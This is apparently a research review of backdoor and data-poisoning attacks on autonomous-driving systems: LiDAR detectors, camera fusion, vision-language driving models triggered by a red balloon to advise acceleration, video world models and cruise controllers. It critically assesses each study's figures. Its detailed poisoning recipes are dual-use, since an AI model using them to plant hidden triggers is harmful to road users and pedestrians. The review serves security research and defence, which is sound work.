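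Here $x$ is a clean scan from the set $S_t$, $x'$ is the same scan with the trigger centered at $\tau_c$, and $f$ gives the surrogate's internal features for the car. The function $D$ measures how far apart two sets of features are, and the constraint keeps the trigger within a distance $\epsilon$ of the car's center $v_c$. The search aims to find the place on the roof where the trigger changes these features most. Adding up the change over many scans favors a place that works in different surroundings.

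The attacker then deletes the car's box from the labels. In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 14% of the training scans, which came from KITTI, a standard dataset recorded on European streets. They counted a success whenever the detector missed a car carrying the trigger, including any car it would have missed anyway, so the reported success rates somewhat overstate the effect.

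PIXOR missed 92% of the cars carrying a ball with a radius of 40 cm, and 71% when the radius was 20 cm. It missed 74% when the larger ball was placed at random spots on the roof. On clean scans, the poisoned detectors found at most seven percentage points fewer objects than a clean one. Poisoning 2% of the scans was enough to hide more than half of the cars. The attack also worked on PointPillars (83%) and, less well, on VoxelNet (63%). The researchers attribute the weaker result to VoxelNet's use of altered copies of scans in training.

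A car without a box is easy to spot when someone checks the labels, so a second version of the attack keeps the box on every real car and puts the trigger on a fake vehicle that has none. The fake is a cluster of points that looks nothing like a car to a person but produces similar features in the network. To create one, the researchers searched for a way to shift a real car's points into different cells of a fine grid while keeping the features close to the original. They then placed the fakes in parts of the scan with a similar density of points. When fifty people searched 50 scans for vehicles, they recognized the fakes in only 13.5% of their observations.

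This version hid 75% of cars at the same poisoning rate. *Mirage* lists the study among attacks that need altered labels. That is true of the first version, but the labels in the second would probably pass a check. Both versions are file poisoning, because the attacker has to insert points into recorded scans.

### Trials with a real car

In the physical test, Zhang and colleagues drove a car with a mounted LiDAR unit toward a black sedan that had real objects on its roof, closing from 30 meters to 5 meters. The detectors had learned the trigger from simulated points.

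| Object on the roof | Scans | Success with deleted boxes | Success with fake vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, as in training | 130 | 97% | 89% |
| Cargo bag, as in training | 187 | 96% | 94% |
| Cargo bag, moved 10 cm sideways | 427 | 92% | 89% |
| Cargo bag, sedan moving | 256 | 95% | 93% |
| Cardboard box instead of the bag | 194 | 76% | 68% |
| Suitcase instead of the bag | 191 | 76% | 65% |

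The ball worked better on the road than in the edited scans, where the two versions scored 92% and 75%. This is probably because a single sedan at close range returns many points, while KITTI's scans also include distant and partly hidden cars. The trial is good evidence that simulated rays can stand in for a large object nearby. It doesn't show what happens at longer distances, which matter because a car traveling at 100 km/h can't stop within 30 meters.

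The 187 scans are also not fully independent, since at ten scans a second, a common rate, they amount to about 19 seconds of driving. A large object on the roof changes a car's outline and might confuse any detector, but the researchers don't report how a cleanly trained detector handled the sedan with the bag. The test was also open-loop.

### Smaller triggers

*BadLiDet*, a 2023 attack by Li, Wen and colleagues, avoids using a large, easily noticed object such as a cargo bag more than a meter long. According to *Mirage*, it makes small changes directly to the raw points, doesn't depend on a particular trigger shape, and works on several types of detector. But small changes are harder to reproduce with a real object, because a small object may return only a few points, and those points vary with distance and angle.

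*Mirage* has a similar problem. It computes a patch of 250 points on a surrogate model and adds it to cars in the training scans, leaving the labels correct. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, PointPillars detected pedestrians and cyclists with the patch as cars, with a success rate of 73%. But the tests placed the patch at the center of each victim's bounding box, where a person's body would block much of the laser light from reaching a real object. The patch's points also have random brightness values that aren't constrained to match any particular material. The paper leaves open whether the attack is physically practical.

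### Choosing a coating

Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *MOBA*, start from the material. They wanted a small trigger that reflects reliably from many angles, so they gave each candidate material $M$ a score,

$$\lambda R_{\text{specular}}(M)+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{diffuse}}(M).$$

$R_{\text{specular}}$ is the share of light that the surface reflects like a mirror, and $R_{\text{diffuse}}$ measures the light it scatters. The researchers set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.2, so scattering counts four times as much as mirror-like reflection.

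Fresnel's equations give the mirror-like part of the reflection from a material's refractive index $n$ at the laser's wavelength. When the beam hits a non-metal head-on, the fraction reflected this way is $\left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^2$. For titanium dioxide, the pigment in most white paint, $n$ is 2.51 and the fraction is about 18%. The table gives the average values over angles from 0° to 80° and the success rate each material later achieved as a real trigger.

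| Material | Mirror-like | Diffuse | Score | Success rate outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 95.91% |
| Aluminum | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 37.25% |
| Copper | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 78.43% |
| Paper | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 46.05% to 50.98% |

The score correctly ranks the best material first but ranks the others badly. Aluminum comes second on the score and last in the test, behind paper. The ranking also depends heavily on the choice of weight. With $\lambda$ at 0.3, aluminum would score 0.30 and titanium dioxide 0.25, so the formula would have selected the worst material in the experiment. Chaturvedi and colleagues call the score a heuristic, and the outdoor comparison is much better evidence for the paint than the score is.

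### Simulating the coating

The next step was to calculate how bright the coating should look in the training scans. For rough surfaces, the researchers used the Oren–Nayar model,

$$R_{\text{diffuse}}=\frac{\rho}{\pi}\Big(A+B\,\max(0,\cos\Delta\phi)\,\sin\alpha\,\tan\beta\Big).$$

$\rho$ is the share of light that the material scatters. $A$ and $B$ depend only on the surface's roughness $\sigma$, with $B=0.45\,\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+0.09)$ and $A=1-\sigma^2/(2\sigma^2+0.66)$. A perfectly smooth matte surface has $A=1$ and $B=0$, so it looks equally bright from every side. Roughness lowers $A$ and adds the second term, which makes the surface brighter when the viewer is on the same side as the light. $\Delta\phi$ is the angle between the incoming and outgoing light, seen from above the surface. The incoming and outgoing light each make an angle with the perpendicular to the surface, and $\alpha$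 is the larger of these angles and $\beta$ the smaller.

A scan doesn't record these angles, so the attack replaces the terms that contain them with averages. If $\Delta\phi$ is equally likely to have any value, $\max(0,\cos\Delta\phi)$ averages $1/\pi$. If the light arrives and leaves at the same angle $\theta$, then $\sin\alpha\tan\beta$ becomes $\sin^2\theta/\cos\theta$. Averaging this over all directions above the surface, with weights of $2\sin\theta\cos\theta$, which favor middling angles, gives

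$$2\int_0^{\pi/2}\sin^3\theta\,d\theta=2\cdot\frac23=\frac43.$$

Putting both averages into the model leaves

$$R_{\text{diffuse}}\approx\frac{\rho}{\pi}\left(A+\frac{4B}{3\pi}\right),$$

which contains no angles. For titanium dioxide, with $\rho=0.95$ and $\sigma=0.70$, the result is about 0.26, whatever the position of the car.

The first average doesn't suit LiDAR very well. In most units the laser and detector sit next to each other, so the detected light returns along its outgoing path and $\Delta\phi$ is zero. The average would then be 1 instead of $1/\pi$, which would raise the simulated brightness by 40%, to about 0.37.

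To account for distance, the attack keeps the trigger's size fixed and changes the number of points on it. For a plate of width $w$ and height $h$ at distance $d$, the numbers of points across and down are

$$n_y=\max\left(m_l,\frac{s\,w}{d}\right),\qquad n_z=\max\left(m_l,\frac{s\,h}{d}\right),$$

where $s$ reflects the sensor's resolution and $m_l$ is a minimum. Suppose a plate gets 8 × 12 points at 10 meters, 96 in all. At 20 meters it gets 4 × 6, or 24, because doubling the distance halves the number in each direction. The minimum stops the trigger from disappearing far away, but it can also leave the simulated plate with more points than a real one would return.

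### Outdoor results

The attacker in *MOBA* alters scans and labels in a public dataset and releases the result, so this attack also combines file poisoning with a physical trigger. The trigger is a plate, simulated on cars' rear windows, where it stands out because glass returns few points. In most experiments, the researchers poisoned 15% of KITTI's training data and shrank the labeled boxes of the affected cars. To test the attack outdoors, they attached a real plate of about 20 × 30 cm, disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign, to a car and recorded roughly 500 pairs of scans and images.

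The table shows the success rates for shrinking the box. MVX-Net also uses a camera. The last two columns give the results without the brightness model and without the distance scaling.

| Detector | BadLiDet | Zhang and colleagues' attack | MOBA | No brightness model | No distance scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxelNet | 49.72% | 43.28% | 93.87% | 84.35% | 79.59% |
| SECOND | 40.17% | 34.29% | 94.00% | 57.14% | 79.59% |
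| PointPillars | 46.17% | 39.51% | 90.23% | 53.06% | 85.68% |
| MVX-Net | – | – | 95.91% | 81.63% | 79.59% |

The paper's headline figure of 93.50% is the average of MOBA's four results. Its claimed lead of more than 41 points over earlier attacks is harder to reconstruct. The number fits if the baseline is the average of 49.72%, 43.28% and 63.26%. The last of these is the result on MVX-Net for *BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier attack by some of the same researchers. The first two are for VoxelNet alone, although the paper describes them as averages. Over all three LiDAR-only detectors, MOBA leads BadLiDet by 47 points and Zhang and colleagues' attack by 54. It leads BadFusion by 33 points.

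Chaturvedi and colleagues gave every attack the same small plate to make the comparison fair. The low figures suggest that MOBA's simulation prepares a detector better for a plate of this size. The 2022 attack does work with its own trigger, the cargo bag, which had hidden a real sedan in 96% of scans.

According to the text, removing either component causes a loss of 10 to 15 percentage points, but the losses in the table range from 5 to 37 points. The two largest come from removing the brightness model.

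These percentages probably rest on far fewer than 500 scans. The figures 95.91%, 93.87%, 81.63% and 79.59% match 47, 46, 40 and 39 out of 49. A separate breakdown by viewing direction gives 91.67%, 88.88% and 96.42%, which fit 11 of 12, 8 of 9 and 27 of 28, again 46 of 49 in total. Success could mean either the share of boxes that shrank or the average amount by which they shrank. If these fractions are right, it means the share, and each scan accounts for about two percentage points.

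Varying the simulated brightness at random may work about as well as calculating it, perhaps because the network learns to rely on the plate's shape. On MVX-Net, random brightness values scored 91.83%, two scans fewer than the Oren–Nayar values, while a fixed brightness of 0.5 scored 79.59% and leaving brightness out scored 81.63%.

The results by distance are less consistent. With scaling, the attack succeeded in 100% of close scans, 80% at medium range and 100% far away. Without scaling, the rates were 69%, 30% and 69%. An average of these last three rates can't exceed 69%, but the main results report 79.59% and 85.68%, so the distance test must have used different scans or contain an error.

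Poisoning less of the data weakened the attack but did not stop it. On VoxelNet, the success rate was 90% with 10% of the data poisoned and 70% with 5%.

### Whether a camera helps

Zhang and colleagues describe sensor fusion as a straightforward defense, since a camera could still detect a car with a bag on its roof. How much it helps depends on how the system combines the sensor data. Many fusion networks project each LiDAR point onto the camera image, attach the image features at that pixel to the point, and pass the enriched points to the rest of the network.

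This step discards most of the image, which makes attacks through the camera difficult. In a trigger of 15 × 15 pixels, usually only 25 to 35 of the 225 pixels coincide with a LiDAR point, and those pixels change with each scan, so a detailed pattern reaches the network in fragments. BadFusion instead uses a patch of one color, so it doesn't matter which pixels are kept, and places it where the LiDAR points on the car are densest. A separate network predicts that area from the camera image, because the attacker would not have the victim's LiDAR data on the road.

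Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 15% of KITTI's training data. They changed the images and shrank the labeled boxes but left the LiDAR points unchanged. They compared BadFusion with three attacks designed for ordinary images. The table shows the share of test cars whose boxes shrank.

| Fusion network | BadDet | UntarOD | OptimizedTrigger | BadFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVX-Net | 39.32% | 46.74% | 49.49% | 95.28% |
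| Focals Conv-F | 6.91% | 7.89% | 5.45% | 90.54% |
| EPNet | 5.93% | 92.03% | 95.45% | 92.44% |

On Focals Conv-F, fusion did protect against the older attacks. EPNet blends the pixels around each LiDAR point, so more of the trigger gets through, and two of the older attacks worked as well as BadFusion. The researchers found that the MVX-Net networks with middling figures had learned to shrink boxes whether or not the trigger was present, so those figures don't show partial success. The networks' precision score on clean data fell from 93.75 to between 18.90 and 64.98.

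The paper plates in *MOBA* scored similarly, at about 50%, apparently also on MVX-Net. Either the backdoor responded to any plate about half the time, or the network shrank many boxes regardless of the plate. *MOBA* reports clean scores of about 90 for the LiDAR-only detectors, but it gives no clean score for MVX-Net and no success rate for the same car without a plate.

BadFusion adds its patches by editing images and reports no physical trial. Patches between 10 and 50 pixels wide shrank at least 90% of bounding boxes, which suggests that a real sticker might work at different distances.

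MOBA also attacks a network that combines LiDAR with camera images, but it changes the LiDAR points instead of the images. The network, MVX-Net, extends VoxelNet with a camera. MOBA shrank 95.91% of bounding boxes on MVX-Net, slightly more than on VoxelNet. When the goal was to make the car disappear, it succeeded 58.33% of the time on MVX-Net and 95.33% on VoxelNet. The images may have helped MVX-Net detect the car but not estimate its size, although the difference could also come from the networks themselves.

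In both attacks, one sensor supplied correct data throughout, but this offered limited protection. The fusion network learns from a single set of labels, so poisoned labels train it to output the wrong box even when the other sensor's data are normal. None of these studies tested a system that makes a separate decision from each sensor and uses a camera detector trained on clean labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could respond with a trigger that combines an object for the LiDAR with a colored sticker for the camera.

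### Augmented point clouds

Real scans are expensive to collect, so developers also generate new training examples from existing ones, a practice called data augmentation. In *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026) found that augmentation strengthened the effect of poisoned data in one setting. Some researchers expect augmentation to dilute the poison, because a generator tends to reproduce the most common features of its data.

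They trained a classifier to distinguish two kinds of object, using 1,500 shapes of each. To poison a shape in the target class, they deleted half of its points at random and kept its label. In one version, they trained the classifier on these shapes directly. In the other, they first trained a generative network on them, then trained the classifier on the target-class shapes that the network produced.

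The success rate is the number of additional target objects that the classifier misses after poisoning, divided by the total number of test objects. With 40% of the target class poisoned, the success rate was 5.8% without the generator and 17.6% with it. With 10% poisoned, the rates were 1.2% and 6.4%. Only half of the 600 test objects belong to the target class, so a success rate of 17.6% means that the classifier missed an additional 35% or so of the target objects.

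The generator tripled the damage at the highest rate, probably because it learned to produce incomplete shapes. But the data came from ModelNet, a collection of computer-aided design models, and contained no road scans. The attack had no trigger, so it was availability poisoning, not a backdoor. Using a model in which they set some links between functions by hand, Lazrag and colleagues estimate that the probability of disrupting a vehicle's decisions rose from 4% to 13%.

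The closest evidence on backdoors in driving data concerns simpler kinds of augmentation. BadFusion still succeeded more than 90% of the time against models trained on randomly rotated, scaled and flipped data. Zhang and colleagues had more effect by adding scans of correctly labeled cars with various objects on their roofs. Adding as many of these scans as there were poisoned ones lowered the cargo bag's success rate from 94% to 77%.

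## Physical triggers against models that describe, predict and drive

The detectors in the earlier experiments output boxes, labels or lane lines, and separate software decided how the car should respond. Some newer driving models combine these steps. A vision-language model (VLM) uses sentences to answer questions about camera images, including what the car should do next. A world model predicts how the scene will look a moment later, and an end-to-end policy computes steering and throttle. An attacker who poisons such a model can train it to choose a dangerous action even when it describes the road correctly.

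### A red balloon and the advice to accelerate

*Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presented BadVLMDriver, which uses everyday objects as triggers. In this scenario, a car queries a VLM for a high-level decision, such as slowing down, and conventional planning software turns the answer into control signals. The attacker supplies the VLM and so controls both its training and its data.

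The researchers took 3,000 front-camera images from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. They used an image-editing model to add the trigger to each one, with a short written instruction such as "Add a traffic cone in the street". They then showed each edited image to the unpoisoned VLM and asked for the safe action. A second language model replaced only the action in each reply, so that advice to slow down for the cone became advice to brake suddenly. The rewritten replies still fit their scenes and vary as much as ordinary ones.

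Each poisoned pair of image and reply has a benign counterpart, made up of the same photograph before editing and the VLM's original reply to it. Training minimizes a blend of two losses,

$$-\alpha\sum_{\text{poisoned}}\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid\hat x,q)\;-\;(1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{benign}}\log p_\theta(y\mid x,q),$$

where $x$ is an image, $q$ the question and $y$ the reply, and the hats mark poisoned versions. The factor $\alpha$ sets the weight of the backdoor relative to normal behavior, and values between 1/6 and 2/3 worked best. The two images in a pair differ in little except the added object, so the network learns to connect the object with the changed advice.

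The next table shows how much the attack depends on these two steps. The trigger is a balloon, the target action is sudden acceleration, and the VLM is the open model LLaVA-1.5. The attack success rate is the share of images with the trigger for which the reply recommends the target action, and the false attack rate is the same share for images without the trigger.

| Training | Attack success rate | False attack rate |
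|---|---|---|
| Rewritten replies and benign counterparts | 83.3% | 0.3% |
| One fixed reply instead of rewritten ones | 96.1% | 37.6% |
| No benign counterparts | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The last model has the highest success rate, but it would be useless to an attacker because it recommends accelerating on almost any road. A success rate for a VLM therefore means little without the false attack rate.

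In the main test on 1,000 other nuScenes images edited in the same way, the success rate for acceleration ranged from 57.8% with a fire hydrant to 89.5% with a balloon. The paper doesn't explain why the balloon's rate was 83.3% in the comparison above. For MiniGPT-4, another VLM, the rates ranged from 60.7% to 78.7%. The poisoned LLaVA models lost less than 0.3 points on a standard test of questions about images.

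Ni and colleagues also tested the poisoned LLaVA model on 100 real photographs of people holding red balloons, some they took and some they found online. The model recommended sudden acceleration for 92% of them, with a range of about 85% to 96% from sampling error. This test is better evidence than the larger one on edited images, where the network could have been responding to traces left by the editing software. The photographs contain no such traces, so the network must have learned to recognize the balloon itself.

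The researchers don't report an unpoisoned model's answers for the same photographs. This matters less here than in the mud and cone experiments, since an ordinary VLM is unlikely to recommend accelerating toward a pedestrian in 92 cases out of 100. A greater limitation is that each output is only a written recommendation about a single image. The recommendations weren't tested on a moving car, and planning software with its own pedestrian detector might not follow them.

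### Trash bins, graffiti and reflections

Some experimental planners use a language model that receives no images and chooses actions from other software's text description of the scene. Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, planted backdoors in such planners, using a roadside object such as a gray trash bin as the trigger. They generated scenes with a simulation tool, had a VLM describe them, and rewrote the reasoning and decisions for scenes that matched the trigger. They also included scenes that differed slightly from the trigger and kept the correct decisions, so that the model would not react to similar scenes. The attack succeeded in 65% to 90% of cases. On a real road, it would also depend on whether the captioning software mentioned the trigger object.

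In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a trigger that combines graffiti with a question in another language, such as Chinese instead of English. They used a diffusion model to paint the graffiti onto walls in the training images. With 10% of the data poisoned, the combined trigger succeeded every time on both sizes of the VLM they attacked. The table gives averages over poisoning rates of 2.5%, 5% and 10%.

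| Trigger | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti only | 30.00% | 11.67% |
| Question in another language only | 85.00% | 95.00% |
| Both | 86.67% | 90.00% |

The language of the question accounts for nearly all of the effect, and on the larger model the graffiti didn't help. Someone spraying graffiti can't change the language of the questions a car's software sends to its VLM, so the physical part of this attack is weak on its own. The individual success rates are all multiples of 5%, so each probably comes from only about 20 test questions.

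Wang and colleagues attribute the weak result for graffiti to the model's image encoder, which they did not retrain and which tends to be insensitive to local changes in texture. LLaVA-1.5's image encoder was also frozen in the balloon experiment. The balloon may have worked better because it is a distinct object that such an encoder already represents, whereas graffiti on a distant wall is part of the background.

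A backdoor can also make a VLM dangerous by slowing it down. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) overlaid faint reflections on 10% of the training images and put a long, irrelevant passage before the correct answers for those images. The share of triggered images that produced the passage ranged from 0% to about 46%, depending on the model, the passage and the reflected object. In one case, the average answer grew from 177 to 229 words. Longer answers would delay a car only if its software waited for the whole answer. The reflections existed only in the image files, so the experiment doesn't show whether a real reflection on a windshield would work.

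### A rider who disappears from the predicted video

A video world model learns without human labels by predicting the next frames of a recording from a few earlier ones, with the actual frames as the correct answer. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) exploited this in VaViM, an open video model for driving. Its companion, VaVAM, adds an action module that uses VaViM's internal features to predict the car's next positions.

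Each training window has eight frames from the front camera, four of context and four of the future. To poison a window, the researchers inserted an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the four context frames. They adjusted the rider's size and position across frames to imitate an approach, and matched the lighting to sun, rain or night. They left the four future frames unchanged, with no rider on the road. The model therefore learns to predict an open road when a rider in yellow appears in the context frames.

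Every frame the model learns to predict is an authentic recording, and the trajectories that train the action module are unaltered. A check of the future frames alone would therefore miss the poisoning, but someone who played all eight frames would see the rider vanish between the fourth and the fifth. The attack poisons the training files, and the rider in the tests was also added by image editing, so the experiment did not test the trigger physically.

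Shuai and colleagues fine-tuned VaViM on 28,130 windows from nuScenes, with about 2.5% or 5% poisoned. They then froze the model and trained the action module on clean trajectories. In the main test, the rider appears in all four context frames. The attack on video prediction counts as successful if no rider is visible in any of the four predicted frames. The path counts as unsafe if the car keeps going when it should slow down or stop.

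| Video model and test object | Rider or object erased | Unsafe path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, yellow rider | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% poisoned, yellow rider | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poisoned, yellow rider | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| 5% poisoned, blue rider | 34.2% | 29.7% | 24.6% |
| 5% poisoned, yellow bicycle | 39.9% | 36.8% | 31.4% |

The comparison with the clean model strongly suggests that poisoned video data can make a cleanly trained action module unsafe. Ordinary quality measures did not reveal the problem, and the poisoned models scored slightly better than the clean one on images without the rider. When the rider appeared in only some of the context frames, the joint success rate of the model with 5% poisoning fell from 86.2% to 64.8%.

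The researchers attribute the unsafe paths to the rider's disappearance from the predicted future, but the figures only partly support this. With 2.5% poisoning, the rider disappeared from every predicted frame in 86.2% of windows and remained visible in at least one frame in the other 13.8%. The path was unsafe in 83.8% of windows, and 70.0% had both an unsafe path and full erasure, so 13.8% had an unsafe path without full erasure. The car therefore kept going in practically every window where the rider had not fully disappeared. One possible reason is that the action module uses VaViM's internal features, which may no longer represent the rider even when the decoded picture still shows one. A developer who watched the predicted video for missing riders would not have caught these cases.

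The results for the blue rider and the yellow bicycle show that the trigger is fairly specific but not exact. Both objects caused more failures in the backdoored model than the yellow rider caused in the clean model, although the paper doesn't report how the clean model handled these two objects. Anyone in similar yellow work clothes might also activate the backdoor, which would endanger ordinary delivery riders and make the backdoor more likely to be discovered early.

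A path counts as unsafe if its final forward position is at least 1.0, with no unit given. If the unit is meters, the threshold is very low, since a car braking hard from 36 km/h still travels about eight meters. The same threshold applied to the clean model, so it can't explain the difference between the models, but such a low threshold makes the number of unsafe paths poor evidence of how many collisions would follow. The test was open-loop and did not measure collisions.

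### Transfer to other planners

The paper's subtitle calls the attack transferable, meaning here that its effect passes from VaViM to VaViM's own action module. Shuai and colleagues tested no other video model or planner and don't claim that the attack works on all of them. A planner that relied on VaViM's predictions would probably also respond too little to a rider missing from them, but making a planner perform a particular maneuver is harder.

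Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Lies*, studied that harder problem in simulated control tasks outside driving. Their attacker releases a poisoned world model, and the victim trains a controller on its predictions, using only clean data. The poisoned model maps any image with the trigger to a chosen internal state $z^*$ by minimizing

$$\lVert e_\theta(T(o))-z^*\rVert^2,$$

where $o$ is the image, $T$ adds the trigger and $e_\theta$ is the encoder. Further losses shape what the model predicts from $z^*$. The attacker's chosen action keeps the predicted future stable, while every other action leads to a bad state that is hard to leave. The victim's own training then finds that the attacker's action is the best one at $z^*$, although the victim never uses an image with the trigger.

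In the strongest settings, the trigger produced the intended action at every step. The design did not work on a planner that has no trained controller and instead searches through possible action sequences at each step, so the researchers had to build a separate attack for it. They explicitly do not claim an attack that works on every controller, and they did not test printed or other physical triggers.

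### Driving models that output a path and an explanation

Vision-language-action (VLA) models combine camera images and language to produce actions directly. NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1, a driving VLA with 10 billion parameters, outputs a path of 64 points and a written explanation at each step (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026). Their paper, *When and How Severely*, tests the model with noise, fog and changes in brightness. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tests two Alpamayo models in open loop and closed loop. Both studies examine models after training and do not poison them, and there is no known backdoor study of a driving VLA that outputs a path.

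The closest evidence comes from robot arms. *FlowHijack* (2026) uses ordinary arrangements of objects, such as an inverted cup or an open drawer, as triggers in simulation and on a real arm. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports that poisoning 1% of the data was enough to control a robot's movement throughout a task, with four VLA models and in trials on real robots. That attacker had full access to the model while it was being adapted, far more than someone placing objects beside a road would have.

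It is also uncertain whether such backdoors would survive after a car company adapted a purchased model to its own vehicles. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) finds that earlier VLA backdoors are easy to erase by fine-tuning the model on clean data, and tries to build one that persists. A model's written explanation might not expose a backdoor. In the balloon experiment, the poisoned replies presented the dangerous action as the safe one, and an attacker could similarly pair a wrong path with a plausible reason in a VLA's training data.

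### Trajectories of nearby cars

A trigger can also be a movement. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained simulated drivers to turn left suddenly when two cars passed them at the same time, one on each side. The drivers learned through offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of recorded situations, actions and rewards. The attacker is an annotation company that changes the actions and rewards in 10% of the data.

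To generate the trigger, the researchers specified where each car had to be during a given period and let rule-based cars drive in the simulator. A program scored how well each drive met these conditions and changed the starting positions and speeds until one did. The researchers also added near misses to the training data, in which the surrounding cars moved similarly to the trigger without matching it and the agent acted correctly. The poisoned agents failed 78% to 100% of near-miss tests without these examples, since one passing car looked much like two, and at most 13% with them.

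The researchers measured how often the agent failed to reach its destination over 100 closed-loop drives in the MetaDrive simulator. With their main learning algorithm and two cars passing together as the trigger, the poisoned agent failed every time on easy, medium and hard maps. On the hard maps it also failed in 33% of drives without the trigger, compared with 18% for a clean agent, a gap that might make a developer suspicious.

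The trigger did not always keep an agent from its destination. On the hard maps, an agent trained by behavioral cloning failed in 31% of drives with the trigger and 35% without it. But with the trigger, its average deviation from a clean agent's path grew almost twelvefold and its reward fell by about 12%. The main results do not include a test of a clean agent surrounded by the attackers' cars, although the near-miss tests suggest that traffic alone did not cause most of the failures.

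### A cruise controller that overreacts to a rhythm

The controller that carries out the planner's trajectory may have only a few adjustable numbers. A common type, the PID controller, computes

$$u_k=K_p e_k+K_i\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_iT_s+K_d\frac{e_k-e_{k-1}}{T_s},$$

where $u_k$ is the command at step $k$, $e_k$ is the error (for example, the difference between the actual and desired gap to the car ahead), and $T_s$ is the time between steps. Engineers can choose $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ from recorded driving data. Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, in *BADControl*, poisoned those data for PID controllers and for another common type, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR).

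The attacker makes small changes to recorded commands and measurements so that the tuned controller strongly amplifies one rhythm. If $G(\omega)$ describes how the controlled car responds to an oscillation of frequency $\omega$, the attack tries to increase

$$\lVert G\rVert_\infty=\sup_\omega \sigma_{\max}\big(G(\omega)\big),$$

the largest amplification at any frequency. It also requires the controller to remain stable, since engineers would discard one that could not hold a steady gap. The poisoned LQR cruise controller had a maximum gain of 14.31 decibels, or about a fivefold amplification.

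The trigger is a car ahead that speeds up and slows down at the chosen frequency. In one CARLA example, a full cycle took about 11 seconds. The attacker drove in front of an uninvolved car, whose cruise control copied the rhythm. The victim's car, following behind, accelerated and braked at the wrong times and hit the uninvolved car, while the attacker's car drove away undamaged.

Burbano and colleagues report a 100% crash rate in adaptive cruise control, but only when the attacker's maximum acceleration was between 3.5 and 5 m/s². With gentler maneuvers, up to 3 m/s², the rate was 33% for the PID controller and 78% for the LQR controller. Clean controllers never crashed in either range, so the crashes required the poisoning. Other drivers would probably notice a maneuver at 5 m/s², which is about half the acceleration of gravity.

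For lane keeping, the trigger is a series of patches on the road that makes the measured position of the lane oscillate. With the poisoned PID controller, 62% of the simulated car's width crossed into the opposing lane at the worst moment, or about 1.3 of its 2.09 meters. The figure was 43% for the LQR controller and 0% for a clean controller, but the researchers had set the trigger's strength so that the clean car would only just touch the line.

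They also tested the cruise-control attack with two small laboratory robots. A change of 0.25 m/s in the leading robot's speed caused a collision in half the trials, and larger changes caused one in every trial. The robots never collided when the controller was clean.

These two attacks target the driving policy and the controller, not perception. The agents in MetaDrive receive processed information about their surroundings instead of camera images, and the cruise controller receives the distance to the car ahead. Even a perfect perception system would not stop the cruise-control attack, because that distance really is growing and shrinking. In lane keeping, the patches mislead perception, but the backdoor is in the controller, which turns the oscillating measurement into a dangerous swerve.

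## What simulation, small test vehicles and real roads each show

Researchers have reported attack success rates above 90% for edited image files, phone videos and a robot car on a model road, but the figure means something different in each case. Their tests fall into five levels of increasing realism: edited recordings, recordings of real triggers, closed-loop simulation, small vehicles in a laboratory, and full-size cars on closed or public roads.

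### What each level can establish

In tests on edited recordings, researchers digitally add the trigger to images or scans. They can run thousands of cases and give a poisoned and a clean network exactly the same scenes, so these tests are good at showing that a network has learned a backdoor, but they can't show that a real camera or LiDAR would record the trigger in the same way. Simulator images provide the same kind of evidence if the network only labels them. For example, Patel and colleagues put billboards into the streets of towns in the CARLA simulator, but their classifier only labeled the images and did not drive a car.

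The same limit applies to *Safety2Drive* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 70 test items built in CARLA from driving-safety standards, with options to add bad weather, run-time attacks or a backdoor. Li and colleagues poisoned 30% of a YOLOv5 detector's training data so that it would report objects that weren't there, then tested it on ten versions of each of eight kinds of traffic situation. The detector's average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped from 0.809 to 0.517. With a stationary obstacle ahead it dropped from 0.736 to 0.160, but when another car cut in it hardly changed (0.782 to 0.772). The benchmark can also run complete driving systems in closed loop, but the driving scores Li and colleagues report for four of them are without the backdoor, so the backdoor's effect on driving wasn't measured.

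Tests on photographs, videos and scans of real triggers include the effects of the lens, lighting and distance. These tests are still open-loop, even when researchers make the recordings with moving cars, as in the cargo-bag trial.

In closed-loop simulation, researchers can crash a car without hurting anyone and replay the same situation with and without the trigger. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), which studies backdoors planted through the simulator used to train an agent, describes one such pair of runs. Without the trigger, the simulated car waited at an intersection while another vehicle turned. With the trigger, it began to stop, then drove on and hit the other vehicle. The comparison isolates the trigger as the cause, but two runs on video aren't enough to estimate how often the attack succeeds.

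Small laboratory vehicles have real cameras and wheels but usually run very simple software. The Jetbot in the mud experiment ran a short program that kept it centered between the detected lane lines, with no tracking or planning software to correct the detector's errors. Full-size cars can have real brakes and production software, but each run takes time, and researchers choose empty sites and low speeds for safety.

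The table places the main backdoor studies at the most realistic level that each one reached.

| Most realistic test | Study | Trigger | Test sample | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited or rendered recordings | Patel and colleagues | Billboard pictures | Images of 37 simulated traffic lights | Accuracy in reading the lights |
| Edited or rendered recordings | Li and colleagues | Pattern in the image | 80 simulated situations | Average precision |
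| Edited or rendered recordings | *Mirage* | Patch of 250 LiDAR points | Edited scans | Pedestrians and cyclists detected as cars |
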